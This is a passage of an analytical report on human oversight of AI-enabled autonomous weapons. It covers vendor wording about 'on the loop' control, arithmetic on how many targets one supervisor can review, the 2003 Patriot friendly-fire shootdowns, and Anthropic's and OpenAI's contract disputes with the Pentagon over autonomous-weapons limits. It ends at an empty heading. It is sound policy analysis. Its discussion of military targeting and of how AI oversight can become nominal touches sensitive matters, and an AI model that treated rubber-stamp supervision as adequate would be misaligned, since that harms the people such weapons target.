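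Anduril's president, Chris Brose, gave the most candid account in a newspaper interview, *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century* (Douthat, 2026). He called the company's drone wingman "fully autonomous" and said it would operate "under the supervision of human beings" and fire weapons. When Douthat asked what the Pentagon allows, Brose said its policy does not forbid lethal autonomous weapons: "You're not not allowed to do that." This is a better reading of the directive than the one a defense official gave NOTUS a month later. Douthat then asked whether a person formally in the loop might become a rubber stamp. Brose did not answer directly, but said that it depended on the context and that he could imagine the military using such weapons inside declared war zones, after warning ships and aircraft to stay away.

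Most of Helsing's statements concern the HX-2, a strike drone with a range of up to 100 kilometers. In the launch announcement (Helsing, 2024), co-founder Gundbert Scherf said the drone provides autonomy "while retaining full human control and oversight". Helsing also said in the announcement that a single operator can control a swarm. The company's Altra software links HX-2s into swarms. At a London arms fair in September 2025, Scherf told Janes that a new partnership involving Altra aimed for "less operators and more drones" in missions that find and strike targets.

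The loop label for the HX-2 also varies. Helsing sees it as a weapon with an operator "on the loop", according to UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*. Barone (2026) reported in *Helsing's HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac* that company representatives showing an HX-2 training simulator at a trade fair in February 2026 stressed "human in the loop" control. Meta-Defense (2025) covered both with "in or on the loop". Calibre Defence explained that Helsing could technically let the AI decide to attack but leaves the decision to people for ethical reasons, which is also what Western armed forces ask for.

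The right label depends on what the drone does when jamming cuts its link. Janes inferred from Helsing's claims that it could still search for, identify and engage targets. Meta-Defense wrote that it would search for, re-identify and strike "the target". If that means the target an operator already chose, a person has approved the strike and "in the loop" is fair. If the drone may pick a new one, nobody is in or on the loop. A Helsing sales executive told Janes that Ukraine would not use the HX-2's automatic target recognition, to avoid hitting places such as kindergartens.

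Lawyers have begun to use the same vocabulary. In the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026), published on a law-of-war blog at West Point, Gerald Mako used "supervised autonomy" for Anduril's Lattice software and "human-on-the-loop" for both Lattice and Hivemind. But he wrote that the AI in each only proposes actions and cannot authorize lethal force itself, which would put the person in the loop. A weapons reviewer who learns from such an article that "on the loop" includes human approval may accept the phrase from a vendor who means only that a person can veto an action. Mako did warn that automation bias remains a risk and that proprietary algorithms are hard to validate.

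### The five questions

The companies' phrases answer some of the five oversight questions, but none of them includes a reaction time:

| Phrase and audience | Who oversees? | When? | What can they see? | How long do they have? | What can they stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril, "kill switch", television viewers, 2025 | An operator | While the weapon runs | Not given | Not given | The weapon, if a signal reaches it |
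| Anduril, "pop up to the human", investors, 2025 | An operator | Before each attack | Threats the software flags | Not given | The attack |
| Anduril, "under the supervision of human beings", newspaper readers, 2026 | A pilot, ideally flying nearby | During the mission | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Shield AI, "100% a human decision", business audience, 2026 | Whoever sets the commander's intent | Before the system acts | Not given | Not given | Not given |
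| Helsing, "full human control and oversight", press, 2024 | One operator per swarm | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Companies may give the Pentagon the missing figures in private, and reaction times can be secret for good reasons, so their absence does not prove that oversight is weak. But a member of Congress who relies on public statements cannot tell whether a supervisor has a minute or a second per target.

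### What one supervisor can review

A made-up example shows how much the missing number matters. Suppose 30 drones are 40 seconds away from a base, and one supervisor needs 8 seconds to judge each target before deciding whether to stop the shot. The supervisor can judge 40 ÷ 8 = 5 targets, or about 17 percent. The weapon engages the other 25 without anyone having considered them individually, even though the supervisor can in principle veto any shot.

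The general rule is that the share reviewed equals supervisors × seconds available, divided by seconds per target × number of targets, up to a maximum of 100 percent. For the same 30 drones at 8 seconds each:

| Supervisors | Seconds available | Targets reviewed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5 | 17% |
| 1 | 80 | 10 | 33% |
| 3 | 40 | 15 | 50% |
| 6 | 40 | 30 | 100% |
| 1 | 240 | 30 | 100% |

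So the military could restore full review with six supervisors, or by detecting the attack four minutes out. Both are expensive, and the six would have to divide the targets without overlap. Adding supervisors would also defeat one purpose of the product. Anduril launched Lattice for Mission Autonomy as a way for a single operator to manage many systems (McKay, *Anduril Announces Lattice for Mission Autonomy*). Luckey told CBS News he wanted "one guy" commanding 100 aircraft. At 8 seconds each, that person would need more than 13 minutes to look at every aircraft once.

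A supervisor can get around the limit by halting the whole system, which stops every mistaken shot but also lets the real drones through. Another option is to have the software put doubtful targets at the top of the list, so that the supervisor spends the five reviews on those. This works badly when the software is confident in its mistakes, because those targets end up low on the list.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. The group argues that on-the-loop supervision otherwise turns into rubber-stamping. At 5 seconds per target, one supervisor in the example could review 8 of the 30 drones. But the proposal excludes time-critical defensive systems, so it would probably not apply to the defense in this example. It would do more for offensive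 weapons, where a delay of a few seconds seldom gets defenders killed.

### The case for machine speed

The same example also supports the companies' position. If each shot needed approval, the supervisor would approve only five and the other 25 drones would reach the base. Schimpf said defending against drones often takes three people today, one each on the radar, camera and trigger, who are frightened and have minutes at most. Brose said the whole sequence, from detecting a threat to hitting it, has to take seconds. He also described a layered defense in which Anduril's Pulsar system jams incoming drones before anyone shoots, so some of the fastest decisions involve no explosives.

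The second argument for autonomy is jamming. Tseng told Masters of Scale that Russia jams GPS and communications on every mission in Ukraine. A drone that needs constant contact is useless there, however good its operator. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants tighter rules, accepts that this is the strongest operational case for autonomy. It adds that errors are most dangerous when contact is lost, because nobody can correct them.

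The companies' third point is that commanders stay accountable. Schimpf told investors that the commander who employs a weapon is, and should be, accountable for its effects. Luckey makes a related moral argument that the alternative to a smart weapon is often a dumb one, such as a land mine that cannot tell a school bus from Russian armor.

The argument from speed is convincing for shooting down missiles and drones, and the Pentagon already exempts most such defenses from its senior reviews. But the argument from jamming applies equally to a drone hunting trucks behind enemy lines. Brose himself said that there should be a "far higher bar" for sending a machine out to hunt than for defending people under attack. Accountability settles who answers for a bad strike but does not help anyone stop it.

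Jamming does not always rule out supervision. Brose said a pilot flying near the drone wingmen could stay in contact with them where a distant command center could not, and he called this necessary for using the technology ethically. Tseng, by contrast, promotes Shield AI's planned X-BAT jet partly because it can operate with no crewed aircraft nearby. The Pentagon therefore has some choice about how much human contact to require in the aircraft it buys.

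### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defense system, which can run automatically while a crew watches, is a historical test of supervised operation. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft in eleven days.

On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a radar-seeking missile, and the battery received no signal identifying it as friendly. A British military inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. It concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the jet if they had waited, and that their training had not prepared them to recognize false alarms.

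On April 2 another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the system had reported a ballistic missile. Officers ordered the launchers made ready but did not order a shot. The battery fired because it was set to fire automatically.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control. The Tornado case is the more worrying of the two for anyone who relies on supervision, because the people in the loop decided to fire and still accepted the system's mistake. They had one target and about a minute, more than seven times the 8 seconds in the example above. The arithmetic therefore gives an upper limit on useful oversight, because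 it assumes that every review is a good one. Sorting doubtful targets to the top would not have helped the crew, since the jet had met the system's criteria for a missile.

Two shootdowns in a war with tens of thousands of friendly flights do not show that supervised air defense is a bad idea. The Army kept Patriot and mostly changed training, displays and identification. Patriot's software followed fixed rules, so investigators could work out why it had misread an aircraft. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that tracing errors is much harder with machine learning, because engineers train the model instead of writing its rules.

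### Influence on buying and on oversight rules

Luckey and Brose both say that they should not be the ones to set limits on how weapons are used. In March 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Luckey said that anyone who wanted defense companies to be more selective about customers than the law requires wanted a "corporatocracy", according to Fortune (2026). Brose told Douthat that the people who build technology should have no veto over how the government uses it. Defense executives have been much more willing to say how the government should buy.

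Anduril argued in a long manifesto, "Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy", that the largest contractors lack "the software expertise or business model" for what the military needs (quoted in The Nation, 2024). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, called for speed and deregulation in *The Defense Reformation*, published in October 2024. Much of this happened within about a year, according to *The rise of the military-technology complex* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. President Trump signed orders to streamline defense buying. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth abolished the system that had set detailed requirements before the Pentagon could buy anything, and said he meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk".

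The closest match between what companies requested and what the government did involves "other transaction" agreements, contracts that are exempt from most of the normal purchasing rules. Sankar told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the Pentagon should become more comfortable with them, and a 2025 Hegseth directive made them a preferred method for buying software. Companies have many ways to influence defense policy. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that defense lobbying by nine AI companies with Pentagon ties had grown from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. The Army's under secretary, Michael Obadal, used to work at Anduril.

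Rival explanations weaken the claim. NASA invented these agreements in the 1950s, and the Pentagon's annual use of them had already grown from about 1,700 in 2019 to 7,400 in 2024. Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, complained about burdensome purchasing rules on September 10, 2001, before either company existed. The companies probably sped up a change that officials had wanted for years, but that change did not affect the rule on human judgment.

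Replicator fits the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced it in August 2023 as a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Brose had argued in a 2020 book that the Pentagon kept buying better versions of the same platforms, and Anduril urged mass production of autonomous weapons in testimony to a House committee on China. But Hicks presented Replicator as an answer to China's advantage in numbers, and Pentagon officials had been trying to bring in AI and automation since at least the mid-2010s. A shared diagnosis explains the similarity about as well as influence does. Replicator came seven months after the Pentagon reissued its autonomy directive and did not change the directive's text.

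The drone wingman program fails the first check because the Air Force had described what it wanted before Anduril won a place in it. In June 2026 the service gave Anduril and General Atomics contracts to build the first aircraft, with six other companies competing to develop the autonomy software, according to *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026). The software competition could affect oversight more than the choice of airframe. In a February test, Anduril's YFQ-44A switched in flight from one company's software to another's and flew the same mission points under both. If the software also affects what a supervisor sees and when they are prompted for a decision, the Air Force could change the quality of oversight by changing supplier, even though every supplier would still describe its system as "on the loop".

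Autonomous Warfare Command is the closest case, since the policy resembles what the company had already requested. At the Aspen Security Forum in July 2025, Brose asked for an "entirely alternative pathway" to buy large numbers of cheap, intelligent systems (Aspen Security Forum, *From Acquisition to Adoption*, 2025). Fourteen months later, Hegseth announced a command with "service-like authorities" that would combine buying with operations. The company also clearly had access. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Luckey was a guest at the speech and that Hegseth named him a co-director of Project Meridian, a separate study of future warfare.

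Other good explanations exist too. Hegseth cited the lessons of Ukraine. In April 2026 the military had already announced a smaller Autonomous Warfare Command under its command for Latin America, and Defense One reported in June that senators wanted a combatant command for robot warfare. Brose had asked for a new way to buy, which is much less than a new four-star command. Anduril clearly gains from the result, but that is weak evidence of influence when so many others wanted the same thing. The company was already winning very large contracts, including one with the Army that could reach $20 billion, according to Built In's *Anduril's AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever*.

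Tseng made the clearest request on oversight rules when he asked senators in 2023 for "regulatory waivers" for national security AI. He cited President Biden's executive order on AI, issued weeks earlier, which already contained some exemptions of this kind. He was not asking for an end to scrutiny, since he also asked Congress to help build public trust and insisted on rigorous validation before any AI pilot carries out a strike.

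Faster procurement can still weaken oversight even if the rules don't change. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that once troops have a system, the conditions for supervising it are largely fixed, and it wants companies to show that human oversight works before they get a contract. Buyers could use detailed requirements to specify how many targets a supervisor may handle or what the screen must show. Officials who drop such requirements to save time may end up with whatever supervision the vendor designed.

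Congress may have only a short time to settle this for the new command. The Pentagon's November 30 memo directs the team setting up the command to confer with Congress on its buying powers and service-like authorities by December 31, and to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027. If Congress does not pass legislation, Hegseth can delegate the authorities he already has, according to Vincent's account of the memo. The command could then start work without a law that might have included a standard for human judgment.

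## Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms

Anduril's executives think a supplier should leave decisions about the use of its weapons to the government. In early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, insisted on keeping two limits on military use, and the Pentagon canceled Anthropic's contracts. Within hours OpenAI had an agreement with the Pentagon, and it publicly claimed nearly the same limits. The two companies differ mostly in contract wording.

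### From the January memorandum to the blacklist

In an AI strategy dated January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, ordered its buyers to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by July 8. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed the strategy, wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy lists what an AI company forbids its customers to do with its models. Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model does something its makers and users did not intend. One of the strategy's seven lead projects was to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking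 it, so the "any lawful use" terms would cover AI used in military strikes.

The Pentagon and Anthropic had already been arguing about such a clause for months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei,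 and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, traded emails and draft clauses from December to early March.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the government shut a company out of sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits.

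Amodei refused on February 26, saying the company could not "in good conscience" agree. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest draft had made "virtually no progress" on the company's two exclusions, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

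On February 27, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with the company. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Hegseth formalized the designation on March 3, but on March 4 Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

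The department had other suppliers. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by Annett and Giordano, describes the department's plan to run models such as xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. Hegseth's January order applies to all of them, but OpenAI published part of its contract, so that contract is the best place to see what "any lawful use" means once a company has negotiated over it.

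### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March and again, after a full review, on August 27. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand and exceeded its authority under that law. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models. Lin also noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. But she accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes.

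The federal appeals court in Washington, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the second designation and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). This designation rests on a broader law from 2018. In the opinion, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas read the law to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic argued that it has no remote kill switch. Katsas answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

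Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed beside "sabotage", must mean something deceptive, and that Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

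Neither court had to decide how much human control a weapon needs. Lin protected a company's right to argue the point in public. The Washington ruling matters more for contracts, because as long as it stands, a lab that holds out for an exclusion has to consider that the Pentagon may treat its refusal as a security risk. I think Henderson's warning about the next vendor describes the incentive correctly, even if no Secretary ever carries out the threat.

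### The wordings side by side

| Text | Wording on weapons | Who sets the limit? | What backs it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon standard clause | "any lawful use" | Congress, the courts and the Pentagon | Existing law and policy |
| Anthropic's military terms | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | Anthropic | The contract only |
| Anthropic's public statement | No "fully autonomous weapons" | Anthropic | The same contract |
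| OpenAI's public red line | No use "to direct autonomous weapons systems" | OpenAI | Its own technical controls and staff |
| OpenAI's contract | No use to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where a rule "requires human control" | Whoever writes the rule, often the Pentagon | The contract and the same controls |

Each company's public wording differed from the wording of its contracts. The difference is large for OpenAI, whose public red line has no exceptions, while the effect of its contract clause depends almost entirely on a condition.

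OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the clause. The military may use the system for "all lawful purposes", which is the Pentagon's own formula. The restriction on weapons then applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Suppose a planner wants an OpenAI model to choose targets for a group of attack drones and send them off. To find out whether the contract forbids this, a lawyer would have to work through three questions:

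1. Is the model acting "independently"? If an officer approves its list of targets, it probably isn't, and the restriction does not apply.
2. Is it directing "autonomous weapons"? If the drones only fly to the targets they receive, the Pentagon might class them as ordinary guided munitions, even though a model chose the targets.
3. Does some law, regulation or department policy require human control in this case? If none does, the use is allowed even when the answer to the first two questions is yes.

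The third question is the hardest for OpenAI because the standard in Directive 3000.09 is human judgment, not human control. The clause applies only where an existing rule requires human control, and for most conventional weapons the lawyer would struggle to find one. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception, since official policy already promises a human in the loop.

A court might read the contract more generously and treat the directive's "human judgment" as a kind of human control, so that any use that breaches the directive also breaches the contract. OpenAI would then gain a right to terminate the contract over a violation that would otherwise be an internal Pentagon matter. That right would have some value, but the Pentagon would have no new duties.

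The next sentence of the contract requires testing before anyone uses AI in "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems". If the agreement ruled out autonomous weapons altogether, as OpenAI's red line suggests, the requirement to test autonomous systems would have little purpose.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says its models cannot end up powering autonomous weapons, citing other safeguards as well as the clause. It runs the models only in the cloud and will not install them on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone. It keeps full control of its "safety stack", which includes classifiers that screen how people use a model and flag forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the government, and cleared researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI also says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later, looser policy would not loosen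 the limits on its models.

The cloud argument holds for drones that must work with their communications jammed, which Shield AI says it designs for, because they cannot reach a model in a distant data center. It is much weaker for software that assigns targets to many weapons at once, which can run in a data center. Writing for CSIS, Bondar and Mande argued that the decision to kill is moving into this kind of software. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on where the computer is.

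OpenAI's staff are "in the loop" in a different sense from a soldier who approves a shot. The company says its researchers will help "improve systems over time", but they are not there to authorize attacks. Of the five oversight questions, the phrase covers who the overseers are (a vendor's employees), but not when they would review a strike, what they would see or how long they would have. As for what they could stop, OpenAI says it could terminate the contract after a violation. The safety stack might block a request sooner if the classifiers recognized it as forbidden, and OpenAI would then have to decide whether to enforce its red line or the narrower clause.

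OpenAI's claim to have locked in today's standards has mattered more since June, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. In the published contract text, the sentence on testing cites the directive's date, January 25, 2023, but the restriction on autonomous weapons refers only to "Department policy," with no date. Other parts of the contract may lock in the 2023 version, but that version already allows autonomous weapons.

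In an internal memo that leaked to The Information, Amodei called the safety layer in the deal "safety theater". OpenAI claimed in a post that other labs had cut their safety guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. That claim has some merit. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that Anthropic also enforced its two limits through safeguards inside the models, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that for the Pentagon the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, had no direct view of how the military used Claude and could not read the risk scores that the military version recorded. Anthropic asked for the stricter promise but had almost no way to tell if the Pentagon broke it. OpenAI is better able to detect a violation, but the promise it obtained is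 weak.

### Where "fully autonomous" draws the line

Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and choose and attack targets automatically. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy.

The word "entirely" narrows the exclusion considerably. A gun that picks its own targets while a soldier watches and can stop it still has a person involved. The Pentagon classes that gun as autonomous, but by Amodei's public definition it probably is not *fully* autonomous. Anthropic's contract phrase, "lethal autonomous warfare", omits "fully" and might cover more. The two sides could easily have signed either phrase and then disagreed about whether it covered a drone swarm with one supervisor.

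The term "fully autonomous" also makes a system's status depend on the last human action before an attack. If a model ranks 60 possible targets for an officer who has ten minutes to review them, the officer has 10 seconds for each. If the officer approves all 60, a person has selected every target, and Anthropic's exclusion does not apply. Without the officer, the same model, with the same rankings and errors, would be fully autonomous and therefore excluded. Yet most of the work of choosing whom to attack happens before the officer sees the list.

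Amodei listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the military's uses of Claude, and US Central Command used the model in the war with Iran. His statement presents such work as part of defending the country and the excluded uses as exceptions. Readers could conclude that only the excluded uses were dangerous.

One objection to Anthropic's terms is that they allow nearly autonomous systems. A commander can comply by keeping one hurried approver, even one who never refuses anything. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 also gave formal approval.

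I think the line is still defensible as a minimum. An inspector can check whether a system needs a person's action before it attacks. It is much harder to establish whether the person gave each target enough thought, and a vendor that cannot see its customer's prompts cannot do so. Requiring approval also slows a force to the speed of its approvers, which limits how many people a faulty model could kill before somebody noticed. But the line misleads people who treat it as a description of everything that could go wrong.

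Anthropic's stated reason for objecting to the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons was reliability. Amodei wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that the guardrails such weapons need "don't exist today". He acknowledged that these weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and said the Pentagon had not taken up an offer of joint research to improve them. This is closer to a product warning than a moral objection, and it is a strong argument for a vendor to make, because the maker should know its model's failures. But the argument will no longer apply once the models pass reliability tests.

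The same reason also applies to uses that Anthropic's line permits. If a model is too unreliable to choose targets alone, its errors will also appear in the officer's list of 60, and whether the officer catches them depends on time and information. Amodei could answer that one check is better than none, which is true, but the term "fully autonomous" does not cover the details that determine how much better. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it for operations, so officials could reasonably argue that those tests should settle the question of reliability.

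In his February 27 post, Hegseth said that Anthropic's true aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He hardly argued about reliability. His argument has all four elements of a frame as Entman defines it. The problem is a company with a veto, the cause is Silicon Valley ideology, the moral charge is betrayal and the remedy is unrestricted access. This frame shifts the dispute from what a machine may do to who decides what it may do.

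The Pentagon had some evidence for that version. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting on December 4 Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would need to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no sign that the company sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, if Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, an executive on the telephone would have been the overseer in an emergency, and officers had good reason to refuse that. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank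 close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but a vendor the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses.

I find this argument persuasive about who should decide but unhelpful about what they should decide. "Any lawful use" is a good standard where there is a law. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a policy that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite or waive. Amodei's complaint about surveillance was that the law had not caught up with AI, and he gave the example of agencies buying records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant.

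### What NSPM-11 requires of vendors

On June 5, three months after the break, Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that also ordered the rewrite of the directive. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, and this extends to subcontractors. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. The White House also ordered the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt models from several vendors more quickly, which would make any one company's refusal less effective.

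In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (EPIC, 2026), the privacy group EPIC criticized the memorandum for paying "lip service" to civil liberties. The clause on disabling systems matters more for the weapons dispute. Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it. On that evidence, Anthropic's old arrangement would meet the new requirement, though the Washington court's reasoning about training might mean it doesn't. OpenAI's arrangement seems more likely to fall short. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud, updates the classifiers and retains "full discretion" over the safety stack, which looks much like an ability to prevent use. The Pentagon could approve these controls in advance, but OpenAI would then keep them only with the Pentagon's permission. NSPM-11 may therefore give officials a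 reason to remove the technical safeguards that OpenAI called stronger than a usage policy.

### What the companies' wording changed

The best evidence of a change in contracts concerns surveillance. Amodei published his example of purchased data on February 26. On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause to their contract that bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The clause covers the specific practice Amodei had raised, and both companies were negotiating with the same department that week. Other explanations are possible. Amodei noted that members of both parties in Congress already objected to such purchases, and OpenAI says it only wanted to make its principles clear. Still, of everything in this dispute, this comes closest to passing all four checks for influence, even though Anthropic's concern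 appears in a competitor's contract.

The added clause forbids *intentional* surveillance, so it also leaves out one of Anthropic's worries, that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

OpenAI announced no such addition on weapons. It and the Pentagon had already agreed on a sentence that let OpenAI state a red line and let the Pentagon keep "all lawful purposes". The January requirement remained nearly unchanged, and the companies kept their language about limits.

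Anthropic's two exclusions spread quickly in public debate. More than 100 Google workers asked their company for similar limits on its Gemini models, according to Fortune. OpenAI said that it had "the same two red lines" and a third on high-stakes automated decisions. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington, as did former military service secretaries, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. Support in court is weaker evidence of agreement with the exclusions, because someone can defend a company against retaliation without holding any view on weapons. The Google workers and OpenAI did take up the limits themselves, which do not include one on AI-assisted targeting.

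The rules changed to Anthropic's disadvantage. Michael warned in his March memorandum that Anthropic could "disable" Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during operations, and NSPM-11 bars vendors from having much the same ability. Anthropic's stand probably prompted that provision, but its wording resembles Michael's, not Amodei's. The White House also gave another motive, blaming earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", a complaint that would make sense even without the Anthropic dispute.

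The dispute also left OpenAI's clause with no rule to refer to yet. If one of the bills that followed became law and required human control over some class of weapons, the restriction would take effect without any change to the contract.

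## Congress tries to define human judgment over weapons

In June 2026 several members of Congress tried to write roughly the kind of rule that OpenAI's weapons clause depends on, mostly through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets Pentagon policy. They agreed that a person must remain responsible for the use of force but disagreed about what that person must be able to do. The version that advanced in the Senate leaves much of that decision to the Pentagon.

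### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its bill in the second week of June by 18 votes to 9, after a week of closed-door sessions, according to MeriTalk. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes what the committee wrote about weapons. It kept the Pentagon directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added a second standard, that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It then listed what a weapon must have:

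- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene in an attack or end it
- fail-safes that let a person take manual control
- adequate monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of what the weapon targeted and why

The weapon must also comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy. The military would have to report failures, unintended behavior and near misses to a central repository, and the Pentagon's operational testing office would check that weapons work in realistic conditions. The administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

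On paper, the list goes further than the directive, which guarantees a way to end an attack in progress only for operator-supervised weapons. But it follows, item by item, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced on June 4 in collaboration with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Kelly asked for these features only "to the maximum extent practicable" and required supervision, intervention and manual fail-safes only "when appropriate given system design".

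That last qualifier could matter more than the list, because the vendor designs the system. Shield AI, for example, says it designs for "zero dependency on connectivity". A company could argue that supervision during the mission is not appropriate for a drone that nobody can contact. The drone would then meet the standard because of the feature that makes it hard to supervise. If the qualifier becomes law, a company's description of its product will help determine what the law requires of that product.

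Most of the committee's text comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, by Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the committee's senior Democrat. Its first policy sentence calls for the Pentagon to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable while maintaining "continuous and rigorous human oversight". The Republican majority accepted the text into the main bill.

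The weakest part of Coons and Reed's bill is its attempt to explain what "appropriate levels" means. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. These levels rank weapons by danger without specifying what an operator should judge, and the bill doesn't attach different duties to them.

The reviews in Coons and Reed's bill repeat most of the directive's checks but require fewer senior officials. The under secretary for research would verify the weapon in both reviews but consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff only before fielding. In 2026 the under secretary was Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. However, each approval would expire after three years, and weapons the Pentagon had exempted under the old process would need a review unless one of the bill's own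 exceptions applied.

### Scoring the text with the five questions

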